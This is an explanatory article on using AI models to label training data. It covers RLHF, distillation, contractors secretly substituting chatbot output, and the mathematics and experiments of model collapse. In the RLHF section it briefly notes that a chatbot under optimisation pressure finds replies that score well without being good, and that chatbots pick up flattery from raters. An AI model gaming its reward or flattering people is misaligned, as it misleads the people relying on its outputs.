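# Using AI models to label training data: what happens when model outputs become training targets

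## How human labels train a language model, and where AI takes over the labelling

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well. To turn the model into a chatbot, they need a second, far smaller dataset, which consists largely of labels. A label, or annotation, is a judgement that someone attaches to a piece of data so that a model can learn from it. It can be a category, a score, a choice between two answers, or a written example answer.

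People labelled the training data for early chatbots. AI systems now supply many of the labels, a change that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chatbots, dates to the arrival of models in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4. Often the developer arranges for AI labelling, but sometimes a paid worker secretly has a chatbot do the job and submits the result as their own, which is called hidden substitution. Discussions of AI labelling tend to conflate three largely separate questions: whether repeated training on model output degrades models, what a human judgement adds that an AI label lacks, and whether anyone can detect or prohibit hidden substitution.

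### One prompt through training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, whose training method other developers then copied. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for one's career. A model trained only to predict text may not answer such a request at all, because it has learned only to continue text. Lambert gives an example from a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, online gambling law and facts about the calendar.

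In supervised fine-tuning, a contractor writes a good reply to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to reproduce that reply token by token. The reply is the training target. This term covers any output that training pushes a model to reproduce, and any judgement that training pushes it to satisfy. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

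Next, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine replies for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and each pair gives a preference label, a record of which reply the contractor preferred. Contractors given the same instructions agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The developer uses these labels to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

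P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores one career reply at 2 and another at 1. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first reply is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 3 the chance is 95%, and with no gap it is 50%. Training then widens the gap a little if the labeller chose the first reply, or narrows it by a larger step if the labeller chose the second, because that choice was further from the prediction.

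Over many labels, the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers settles where the predicted share of labellers preferring each answer matches the real share. Ouyang and colleagues describe this gap as the log odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other. Human disagreement therefore carries some information about how close the choice was. When 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap settles near 1, which reflects a fairly close call. If a labelling model (the AI system that produces labels for another model, or for its own successor) chose A all 100 times, no finite gap would match that share, and the gap would keep widening until something else in the training stopped it.

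In the last stage the chatbot trains against the scores. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, because a chatbot under enough pressure will find replies that score well without being good. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked remarkably well: OpenAI's labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. (A single prompt making the entire trip is a simplification. Each stage had its own set.)

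No person labelled anything in that last stage, which ran on about 31,000 prompts. In 2022, a model was already doing most of the judging, generalising imperfectly from a sample of human labels. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices made by some of their labellers and tested them on the others, the models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers in the training data.

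Many people still do this work. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they believe the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of generated replies. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes microworkers, who label general material for low pay and often do not know the client, from subject experts such as doctors and lawyers. For some tasks, developers do not need preferences because they can use a checker, or verifier. This is anything that accepts or rejects a model's output on grounds outside that model, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker for mathematics, or a person.

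### Why developers want AI labels

The obvious reason to use AI labels is that they cost less. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a hundred thousand comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Time matters nearly as much. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth around $500,000, delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the developer may have to discard much of the early data. Lambert also says that developers who need mathematicians or programmers must book them weeks ahead. If the instructions turn out to be wrong, a model can relabel the same data overnight.

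Consistency is a less certain advantage of AI labels. Lambert says that models from GPT-4 onwards score far more consistently than earlier ones, but he also cites studies in which AI judges contradict themselves and favour their own answers over those of other models. AI labels can also help with tasks that most human raters cannot do, such as comparing two solutions to a hard programming problem. Lambert holds that strong models now write better example answers than most people can at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems. He also reports that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. The case for AI labels is strongest for tasks of intermediate difficulty, which are too hard for a casual rater but which the model can do comfortably.

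### Four routes by which an AI becomes the labeller

**AI-written example answers.** The developer has a model write the replies that contractors used to write, then trains on them. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Laboratories often build a large internal model partly to teach the smaller ones they sell. Lambert judges that AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, and datasets have grown as a result. Alpaca, a public dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens of training text. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has more than a million examples and roughly 10 billion tokens. The developer uses AI-written answers deliberately, chooses the teacher, and normally filters its outputs, a step Lambert calls crucial. At a million examples, software or another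 model does most of the filtering.

**AI feedback.** The developer has a model judge answers instead of writing them, and uses its judgments as the labels. A model in this role is commonly called an LLM judge, and training on its judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), as opposed to human feedback (RLHF). The judge receives a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and a written principle, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principle more closely. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of this idea. A newer variant replaces the general principle with a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. For example, Lambert's book includes a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. It has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer ones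 about clarity and engaging language. A model often writes the rubric as well as applying it, so a person may have set only the general instructions.

With AI feedback, too, the developer chooses the judge and knows which model it is. The developer can compare the model's labels with human labels on a sample, or send the difficult items to people and leave the rest to the model. Lambert reports that some studies found the second arrangement gave the best balance. Companies mostly do not disclose how much of this checking they do.

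**Training on another company's model.** Distillation can also use a teacher model that belongs to another company, and makers of open models commonly train on the output of commercial ones. However, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit customers from using output to develop competing models, and OpenAI holds business customers to the same rule. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek's exchanges included grading tasks with rubrics, which made Claude serve as a reward model for another company's chatbot. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against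 Moonshot in September. These are allegations by competitors, and Anthropic's are based on its own account records.

If they are right, the student's developer knew where its labels came from, and the teacher's owner was not supposed to find out. The developer chose the teacher and could filter its answers, but it could not control how the teacher behaved or when the teacher changed. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

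In hidden substitution, a contractor paid for human judgement pastes the task into a chatbot without telling the company. The contractor chooses the model, which may be whatever free chatbot is at hand, and writes its instructions. The developer then stores the answer as human feedback. Reviewers may look at it, but they do not know which items came from a machine, and nobody has tested that chatbot on that task. OpenAI prohibits its users from presenting output as human-made. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors lost their work for this kind of substitution, and quotes Mercor, a staffing firm whose contracts prohibit it. If a contractor uses ChatGPT to help rate ChatGPT's replies, the model is grading its own work, and OpenAI would have no record of this.

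### Real inputs and invented ones

A preference label is attached to a prompt and two answers, and a model can produce any of these. Models were already writing the answers in 2022. For the evidence on degradation, the source of the inputs matters most. Some datasets use real inputs, such as users' questions, photographs or court judgments, and a model adds the label. In others, all the data are AI-made, with a model writing the question, answering it, and perhaps grading the answer too. Lambert describes pipelines of this second kind, which use a few human examples as seeds.

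Suppose one user in ten thousand asks about a rare disease of sheep. If the prompts come from users, that question still appears at that rate however badly the labelling model handles it, and a vet could still correct the label. If a model writes the prompts and almost never produces one about sheep, the question disappears from the data and the next model has no examples to learn from. AI-written answers to real prompts are an intermediate case. Fine-tuning generally trains the student to reproduce only the answer, so the answers can grow more alike while the questions stay as varied as before.

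Public discussion often misses the difference between using AI to label real inputs and training a model on its own text. Lambert uses "model collapse" to mean that the data progressively narrows when models train repeatedly on their own output, and he associates it mainly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model. Cox applies the same term to contractors who cheat with chatbots. But a contractor who has a chatbot rate real users' conversations is putting AI-made labels on real inputs. That may well do harm, but we can't infer how much from a result about models that train on text they generated.

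### Labels from a system that learned from labels

Both cases share a problem of recursion, because the labelling model learned what counts as a good answer from earlier labels. InstructGPT learned the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. A later model trained on InstructGPT's labels learns those preferences too, along with InstructGPT's mistakes, and can pass both on. No new judgement enters this chain unless someone outside it checks the labels.

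People also make mistakes, probably more than models do on many tasks, but their mistakes are at least partly independent. If nine raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Asking one model nine times helps little if its errors come from a fixed bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data are the reverse. The rule is only approximate, because human raters share biases too, and a reward model will learn a shared bias from either source. Lambert lists flattery and long-windedness among the faults that chatbots pick up from human raters.

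### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can prove mathematically what happens to a chain of self-labelling models under stated assumptions, but they still have to establish that real training meets those assumptions. Training experiments are closer to real training. Researchers change the labeller, hold the rest fixed and measure the effect, usually on models much smaller than the commercial ones. Comparisons of human and AI labels on the same items show where the labels differ, but a disagreement on 10% of items could have a large effect or almost none on a model trained on them.

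The evidence on hidden substitution is different and comes from three kinds of sources. Each field study estimates how many crowd workers used a chatbot for one task, on one platform, at one date. Recognition tests use texts or labels whose origin the researchers know, and count how often people or software misidentify it. Reports on contractor work rely on a few anonymous workers and leaked documents. They establish that the practice exists and show how some employers respond, but they provide far too little evidence to estimate how common it is.

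## Mathematical models of training on a model's own labels

The simplest failure in a chain of self-labelling models is losing a rare label by chance. Suppose people have labelled a collection of items, and one label applies to 1% of them. A developer trains a model that reproduces the label frequencies exactly, then uses it to label a fresh sample of 100 items for training the next model. The chance that the rare label is missing from the sample is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Under replacement, where each generation's labels replace the previous ones, the loss is permanent because the next model has no examples of the label, gives it a probability of zero, and produces a dataset without it.

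A label that survives the first round has a similar chance of disappearing in the second. Overall, the chance that the rare label has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten. Its average share across many such chains of rounds stays at 1% because its share grows in a few of them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that every such chain ends with the same label on every example. Each label's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the rare label remains in about one chain out of a hundred.

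The size of the dataset determines which labels are at risk. In a sample of 10,000, a label with a 1% share almost never vanishes, but something with a share of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of vanishing. A question about a rare sheep disease could face that risk if a model wrote the prompts. Keeping the original labels in the training set prevents them from disappearing completely. Using real inputs also helps if the model can recognise the disease, because chance mainly removes labels that the input doesn't determine.

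### Refitting a bell curve

The best-known theorem of Shumailov and colleagues concerns a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance. The procedure draws some numbers from the curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, then discards them and draws equally many from the estimated curve. As this repeats, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one, and the expected squared distance between the current curve and the original grows without limit.

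Both results occur even when the fitting is done correctly. Each estimated mean differs from the previous one by a random amount, and these errors add up. With 100 numbers per generation and an original variance of 1, the expected squared error of the mean is 0.01 after one generation and 0.1 after ten. The variance is multiplied by a random factor each time. That factor averages exactly 1, but the product of many such factors tends to zero, much as a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves 75% of the starting sum. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical chain loses about 1% of its variance each time and has a little over a third left after 100 generations. With 10,000 numbers, falling that far takes about 10,000 generations, so this kind of collapse is certain but extremely slow for large datasets.

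If the original data are Gaussian, the only error in the example is what Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error. It comes from finite samples, and they regard it as the primary cause of model collapse. They also describe functional expressivity error, which arises when the model cannot represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. A third kind, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, for instance from a biased algorithm or the choice of objective. More data removes the statistical error but not the other two.

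In his master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) strengthens some of the earlier results, which described averages over many chains, into statements that hold with probability one. Collapse occurs in his models unless the data grow fast enough or the developer keeps them.

### Real inputs, labels from the previous model

In the Gaussian chain, the model generates all of the data. AI labelling often keeps real inputs, and *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) analyses that case with linear regression. If the task is valuing houses, each house is a list of d numbers (floor area, age and so on), its true value is a weighted sum of them, and a human valuer's label is that value plus random noise. The first model estimates the weights from T houses that people have valued. It then labels T houses, adding noise of the same size, and the second model learns from those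 labels alone. "Error" here means the average squared gap between a model's valuation and the true value.

Each fit contributes an error of σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is large when there are many weights to estimate and few labels to estimate them from. The errors of successive fits are independent, so they add up, and after n fits

error under replacement = n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

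Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, change one thing: the developer keeps all the earlier labels. In their version the models keep labelling the same T houses, so the nth model in effect learns from the average of n labels per house. The newest label makes up only 1/n of that average. Apart from its noise, it repeats the previous model's valuation, which changes nothing. The noise shifts the weights by 1/n as much as it would under replacement, and adds 1/n² as much squared error:

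error under accumulation = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however long the chain runs.

With 100 features, 1,000 labels per generation and a noise variance of 1, each fit under replacement adds 100/899, or about 0.111, to the error. Ten fits, the first on human labels and the other nine on model labels, therefore give an error of 1.11. If the true values of the houses also have a variance of 1, always guessing the average would give an error of 1, so replacement does worse than that from the ninth fit onwards. Accumulation gives an error of 0.172 after the same ten fits, and its error can never exceed 0.183.

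| Training set of the tenth model | Human labels in it | Error | If the chain continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels from the ninth model | none | 1.11 | Grows in proportion to the number of generations |
| 10,000 labels from the ninth model | none | about 0.3 | Grows without limit, but only logarithmically |
| All 10,000 labels so far | 1,000 | 0.17 | Stays below 0.183 |
| 10,000 human labels | 10,000 | 0.01 | Falls towards zero as people add labels |

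In the second row, the dataset grows by 1,000 labels per generation, but the developer discards all the earlier labels. Both papers consider this case, and it shows that accumulation does not work merely because the dataset gets bigger. In the last row, 9,000 more human labels cut the error from 0.11 to 0.01. Adding 9,000 model labels instead raised it to 0.17, even with accumulation, so the developer would have done better to stop after the first model.

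The error grows in these formulas only because each model adds noise to its labels. Without that noise, each model would recover the previous model's weights exactly and the error would stay at 0.11, provided there are at least as many houses as features. Dohmatob and colleagues also consider 300 features and only 150 fresh houses per generation. Since 150 houses cannot determine 300 weights, each fit preserves about half of the signal, even without noise. After five generations, about 3% of the signal is left, and the model values nearly every house the same. If the models label the same 150 houses every time, the loss happens only once.

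*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the regression to several models that train on one another's output. In this paper, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on true labels for the same inputs. Among models of comparable quality, whether a model collapses depends only on its position in the network of which models train on which others' output. A much weaker model would probably make any model that used its labels less accurate, whatever the network's structure.

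### Why a few rounds can help

Relabelling without added noise can even improve a model. In self-distillation, a model's predictions on its own training inputs become the labels for a new model of the same design. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains why this often raises accuracy at first. The paper studies curve fitting with regularisation, a penalty on complicated functions. The fitted curve can be written as a sum of basic patterns, and each round of self-distillation multiplies the strength of each pattern by D/(D + c), where D is larger for patterns that are penalised less and c sets the strength of the penalty.

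If c stays at 1 (in the paper it changes from round to round), a pattern with D = 9 keeps 90% of its strength each round, and one with D = 1 keeps 50%. After four rounds the first has 66% left and the second 6%. In noisy data the weak patterns are often mostly noise, so the early rounds improve the fit, but later rounds remove signal as well. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted eleven noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved, then became too flat, and after four rounds was zero everywhere. When they self-distilled image classifiers for more than ten rounds, test accuracy also rose and then fell.

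Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe warn against confusing self-distillation with model collapse. In self-distillation, the developer has the original labels and can tune each round against them, whereas a developer who scrapes AI output from the web has no control over how it was generated. Deliberate AI labelling falls between these cases, because the developer picks the labelling model and can stop after one round, but needs some human labels to tell when further rounds start to do harm.

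### Top labels and sampled labels

A model that assigns categories must choose one, whereas a valuation can fall between two numbers. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the consequences with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label calls all of them nurses, and the imbalance grows if those labels enter the next training set. A model that samples its labels, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, preserves the ratio in the data.

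However, a sampled label is right for only 56% of these photographs (4/9 + 1/9), while the top label is right for 67%. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore pick the top label, which amplifies bias more. Similarly, when a judge labels preferences by always picking the favourite, the labels don't record how close the choice was.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far bias can grow when people keep contributing. In each round, m new human labels and k model labels join the dataset. Suppose that training makes a model at most δ more biased than its data. Write s for the model-labelled share, k/(m + k). Once the data have settled at some bias B, the model's bias is B + δ in the worst case, and B must equal s(B + δ), because only the model-labelled share carries any bias. Solving this gives

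largest bias of the model = δ / (1 − s) = δ × (m + k) / m

Bias can reach twice δ if models supply half of the new labels, and five times δ if they supply four-fifths. If there are no human labels, bias can grow without limit.

The bound is more useful when δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto built an image dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs, and ran 90 rounds of feedback. The share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 percentage points when half the new labels came from the model, and by 0.8 when four-fifths did. Overall accuracy improved both times because the dataset was growing. Bias grew much more on a task where the model labels the people in pictures of various activities. For activities where women made up about 70% of the human labels, the first model already applied the label "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% or 97%, depending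 on the share of new labels that came from the model. Because δ was 20 points, the bound quickly passed 100%, so it no longer ruled out any result. In a test with GPT-2 that searched for the most probable wording, one measure of repetition exceeded the bound, probably because that method of generating text doesn't guarantee a small δ.

Training on the labelling model's probabilities, such as two-thirds and one-third, avoids both the rounding that comes from keeping only the most likely label and the noise that comes from sampling one. A developer can get these probabilities from its own model, but a competitor's model may return only text.

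### A small share of wrong labels

The chains so far assume many generations. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, look at a single round in which a fixed share of the labels follows a slightly wrong rule. In the housing example, the AI valuer uses the wrong weights. Let N be the total number of labels, p the share that comes from the AI, and c² the average squared gap between the AI's rule and the true one. For large N,

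error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

The new model learns a blend of the two rules, which differs from the true rule by p times the gap between the two. Squaring that difference gives the second term. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so any fixed share of wrong labels keeps the error above some minimum. According to the paper, even 1% can stop larger datasets from helping.

Training on model labels can leave an error floor, but the floor may be very low. If model labels make up 1% of the dataset and c² = 1, the floor is 0.0001. With 100 features and a noise variance of 1, ordinary sampling error stays above that level until the dataset reaches a million labels. At a 50% share, the floor is 0.25, more than twice the error of a model trained on only 1,000 human labels.

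Under the same formula, AI labels can also be useful. With 1,000 human labels alone, the error is 0.11. Adding 1,000 labels from an AI that was trained on other data and whose rule is nearly right (c² = 0.01) lowers the error to about 0.055. This advantage disappears as the number of human labels grows, and Dohmatob and colleagues find that the best weight for the AI labels tends towards zero. They also examine a scheme that repeatedly mixes in real data to improve the AI labels round by round. With this scheme, error again falls as more data is added, but in their experiments the scheme did worse than training on the real portion alone.

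### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether the models in the accumulation example collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Their error rose from 0.11 to 0.17, which some authors would count as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would not, because the error stayed bounded. Authors who define collapse by how a model benefits from more data would say the models collapsed, because ten times as many labels failed to bring the error down.

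Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it as a rise in error: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. A fourth defines it as a change in the rate at which error falls as data grow. The other four concern the model's output: shrinking variance, the loss or blending of whole groups in the data, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of data that the original distribution would never contain.

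The confusion has led researchers to interpret the same result in opposite ways. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same plot as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues find the same inconsistency within single papers, mainly using the example of Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian theorem. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data. Their theorem, however, includes a result that the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit, and this happens because the mean drifts, not because the variance vanishes. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the variance's contribution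 to the distance tends to zero; it actually tends to a constant, but their conclusion stands. The mean moves in steps proportional to the current spread, so in almost every chain it eventually stops moving. The average distance becomes infinite because of a few chains in which the variance happened to grow first.

More broadly, they argue that the most alarming predictions depend on replacement, which does not resemble how companies train on web text. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for instance, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions. The four authors do regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so they are parties to this dispute.

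The argument is convincing for web text but weaker for labels. According to Lambert, AI-written answers have already largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning. A developer who regenerates all the answers with each new model is replacing the old data, even if the prompts stay the same.

### What information an AI label contains

The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, describes the limit on self-labelling without any bell curves or regressions. Let X be an input, H what a person would have said about it, M the labelling model and L its label. The label depends only on the input, the model and perhaps some random draws that have nothing to do with the person. It follows that

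I(H; L | X, M) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Given the input and the labelling model, the label carries no further information about what a person would have said. If the model assigns a photograph a two-thirds chance of showing a nurse, and then happens to draw "nurse", the best estimate is still two-thirds.

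The equation assumes that the learner already has all the information in the labelling model. A student model usually doesn't, so it can learn a great deal from a teacher's labels. Suppose the human answers to a yes-or-no question are half yes and half no across inputs, and the teacher matches the human answer 90% of the time. For a student that knows nothing about the question, one teacher label gives about 0.53 bits of information about the human answer, compared with 1 bit from the human answer itself. A model that labels data for itself gains no such information. The equation also fails if the label depends on something outside the model, such as a web search, a person's correction, or a checker that decides which labels to keep.

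A chain of models with no outside information may still move in a predictable direction. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies a theorem that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 about Bayesian learners, which start from prior beliefs and update them on evidence. If each learner sees only data that the previous one produced, the chain converges to the prior, which is what the learners would have believed with no data. For language models, the counterpart of the prior would be the built-in tendencies of the model and its training method. Guo and colleagues present this as a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence. If it holds, repeated self-labelling would gradually replace what people taught the model with these built-in tendencies.

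Self-labelling can still be useful, because mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, and training has only limited computing power. The product of two ten-digit numbers contains no information that the numbers themselves lack, but having it saves the work of multiplying them. Similarly, a model may reach a correct answer only after a long chain of reasoning. If the developer uses that answer as a label, the next model can learn to give it directly.

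Mobahi and colleagues make the same observation about self-distillation, which often improves accuracy even though the student receives no new information about the task. The form of the label also matters. A student would need about 90 sampled labels to estimate a two-thirds probability to within five percentage points (one standard error), but only one label if that label states the probability. In both cases, the label makes the teacher's knowledge easier to learn without adding human judgement.

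### From regression to large language models

Most of these theorems describe learners far simpler than a language model. The regression results assume Gaussian inputs and a true rule that is a weighted sum of them. Nobody knows what number to use for d, the number of weights, when the learner is a language model. The parameter count doesn't work because the formula σ²d/(T − d − 1) applies only when there are more labels than weights, and large networks often have far more parameters than labels. Mobahi and colleagues rely on a known link between their setting and extremely wide networks, which real networks match only approximately. *Strong Model Collapse* analyzes a simplified network instead of a real one. In that analysis, poor labels generally harm larger models more, but the effect can reverse once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly. It isn't clear whether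 a given language model is that large.

The theorems also don't account for a developer who tests a model before using it to label data, throws out a bad batch, or goes back to an earlier model. Taori and Hashimoto further assume that the inputs never change, which is reasonable for holiday photographs but less so for chatbots, whose users may change their questions in response to the answers.

A larger dataset reduces random error but doesn't necessarily reduce systematic error. With a million labels, chance alone is likely to eliminate only labels rarer than about one in a million, and the random drift of the Gaussian chain is negligible over ten generations. Among the systematic errors, Taori and Hashimoto's δ may fall as the dataset grows, but c² in *Strong Model Collapse* does not depend on the number of labels. The theory takes c² as given, so it has to be measured for each task by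 comparing the AI's labels with trustworthy ones. In the example with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI labels, a c² of 0.01 halves the error, while a c² of 1 nearly triples it.

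## Experiments that retrain models on model output, with and without checking

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations were as long in total as the original articles. They became the training set for the next model, which wrote the training set for the one after it.

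The researchers measured perplexity on real articles that the models had not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when the researchers kept no human text, but performance worsened only slightly when they put a random 10% of the original text back in each round.

The decline is more obvious in the samples than in the numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. The researchers penalised repetition to test whether it was causing the decline, and perplexity doubled.

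Every generation used real prompts, but the next training set left them out, so each new model trained only on machine-written text. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording. This is similar to always choosing the top label, which amplified bias in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis.

### How fast the text degrades

The speed of the decline can depend on one line of code that controls the random numbers used to generate text. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, retrained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and the software derives its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that makes a run repeatable. In their program, setting one seed for a batch gives every text in the batch the same random numbers. These numbers favour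 the same tokens in many unrelated texts, and training makes those tokens more probable. Reusing the seed in the next generation favours them again.

In StableLM-2-1.6B's output, the share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and a single phrase ended up in every sample. Giving each text its own random seed kept the share above 0.99. With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, much as the theory of accumulating errors predicts. The other three produced incoherent text within three generations, although their phrases stayed varied.

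Liu and Han also found the fault in a peer-reviewed experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model. In one round of its released data, three-quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. They do not know how much this affected its results, and they checked no other published work. The fault cannot explain the decline of OPT-125m, because that model's text was generated with beam search, which makes no random draws.

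### Bias over five rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for subtler damage. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them. In one version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the training text was still human-written. In the other, it wrote the whole biography after reading three human-written examples.

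After each round, the model had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The bias measure is the root mean square, over all 28 professions, of the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women in the same profession. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Gap between men and women | Correct professions | MMLU |
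|---|---|---|---|
| One round on human biographies | 13.2 points | 80% | 42% |
| Four more rounds on the same human biographies | 12.6 points | 74% | 35% |
| Four rounds on half-human biographies, continuing with the same model | 20.4 points | 82% | 34% |
| Four rounds on half-human biographies, training afresh each time | 18.3 points | 79% | 39% |
| Four rounds on fully model-written biographies, continuing with the same model | 13.9 points | 77% | 27% |
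| Four rounds on fully model-written biographies, training afresh each time | 19.7 points | 83% | 39% |

General knowledge fell almost as far on human biographies (second row) as on half-human ones, so most of that loss came from training a small model repeatedly on a narrow set of texts. The accuracy gap between women and men did not grow on human text, so its growth in the other rows is the better evidence of harm from the model's own writing. For nurses, the model was 9 points more accurate about women than about men at the start, and 43 points more accurate after the fifth round on half-human text.

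In the fifth row, which looks like an exception, the gap reached 18.8 points in the second round before it fell. By the fifth round the model scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The gap probably shrank because the model was failing men and women alike.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show any decline. The first round of training on half-human text supports this conclusion because the gap widened by 3 to 4 points while MMLU barely moved. But the gap also jumped by as much as 4 points between neighbouring rounds for no obvious reason, so the pattern across settings is more reliable than any single figure. They also cite an improvement in perplexity, from 16.1 to 10.6, to show that the model seemed healthy. This is weak evidence because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and perplexity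 falls as the model's text becomes more predictable.

### Groups of models that learn from one another

A model that trains only on its own output has nothing to correct its particular errors. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether other models could correct such errors. They divided part of WikiText-2 among the copies of OPT-125m in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16, so that each copy learned from different articles. In each of ten rounds, all the models in a group generated continuations by beam search, and the researchers pooled, shuffled and redistributed these equally among the models. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model of about the same size.

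A single model did best at first, because it trained on all the human text instead of a share of it, but it then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity for both kinds of model. Groups of sixteen started badly and improved. Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with human text in each round helped the single model most, but did not remove the groups' advantage. Random sampling at the usual setting helped the single model only slightly and did not remove that advantage either, so beam search is probably not the main cause of the decline.

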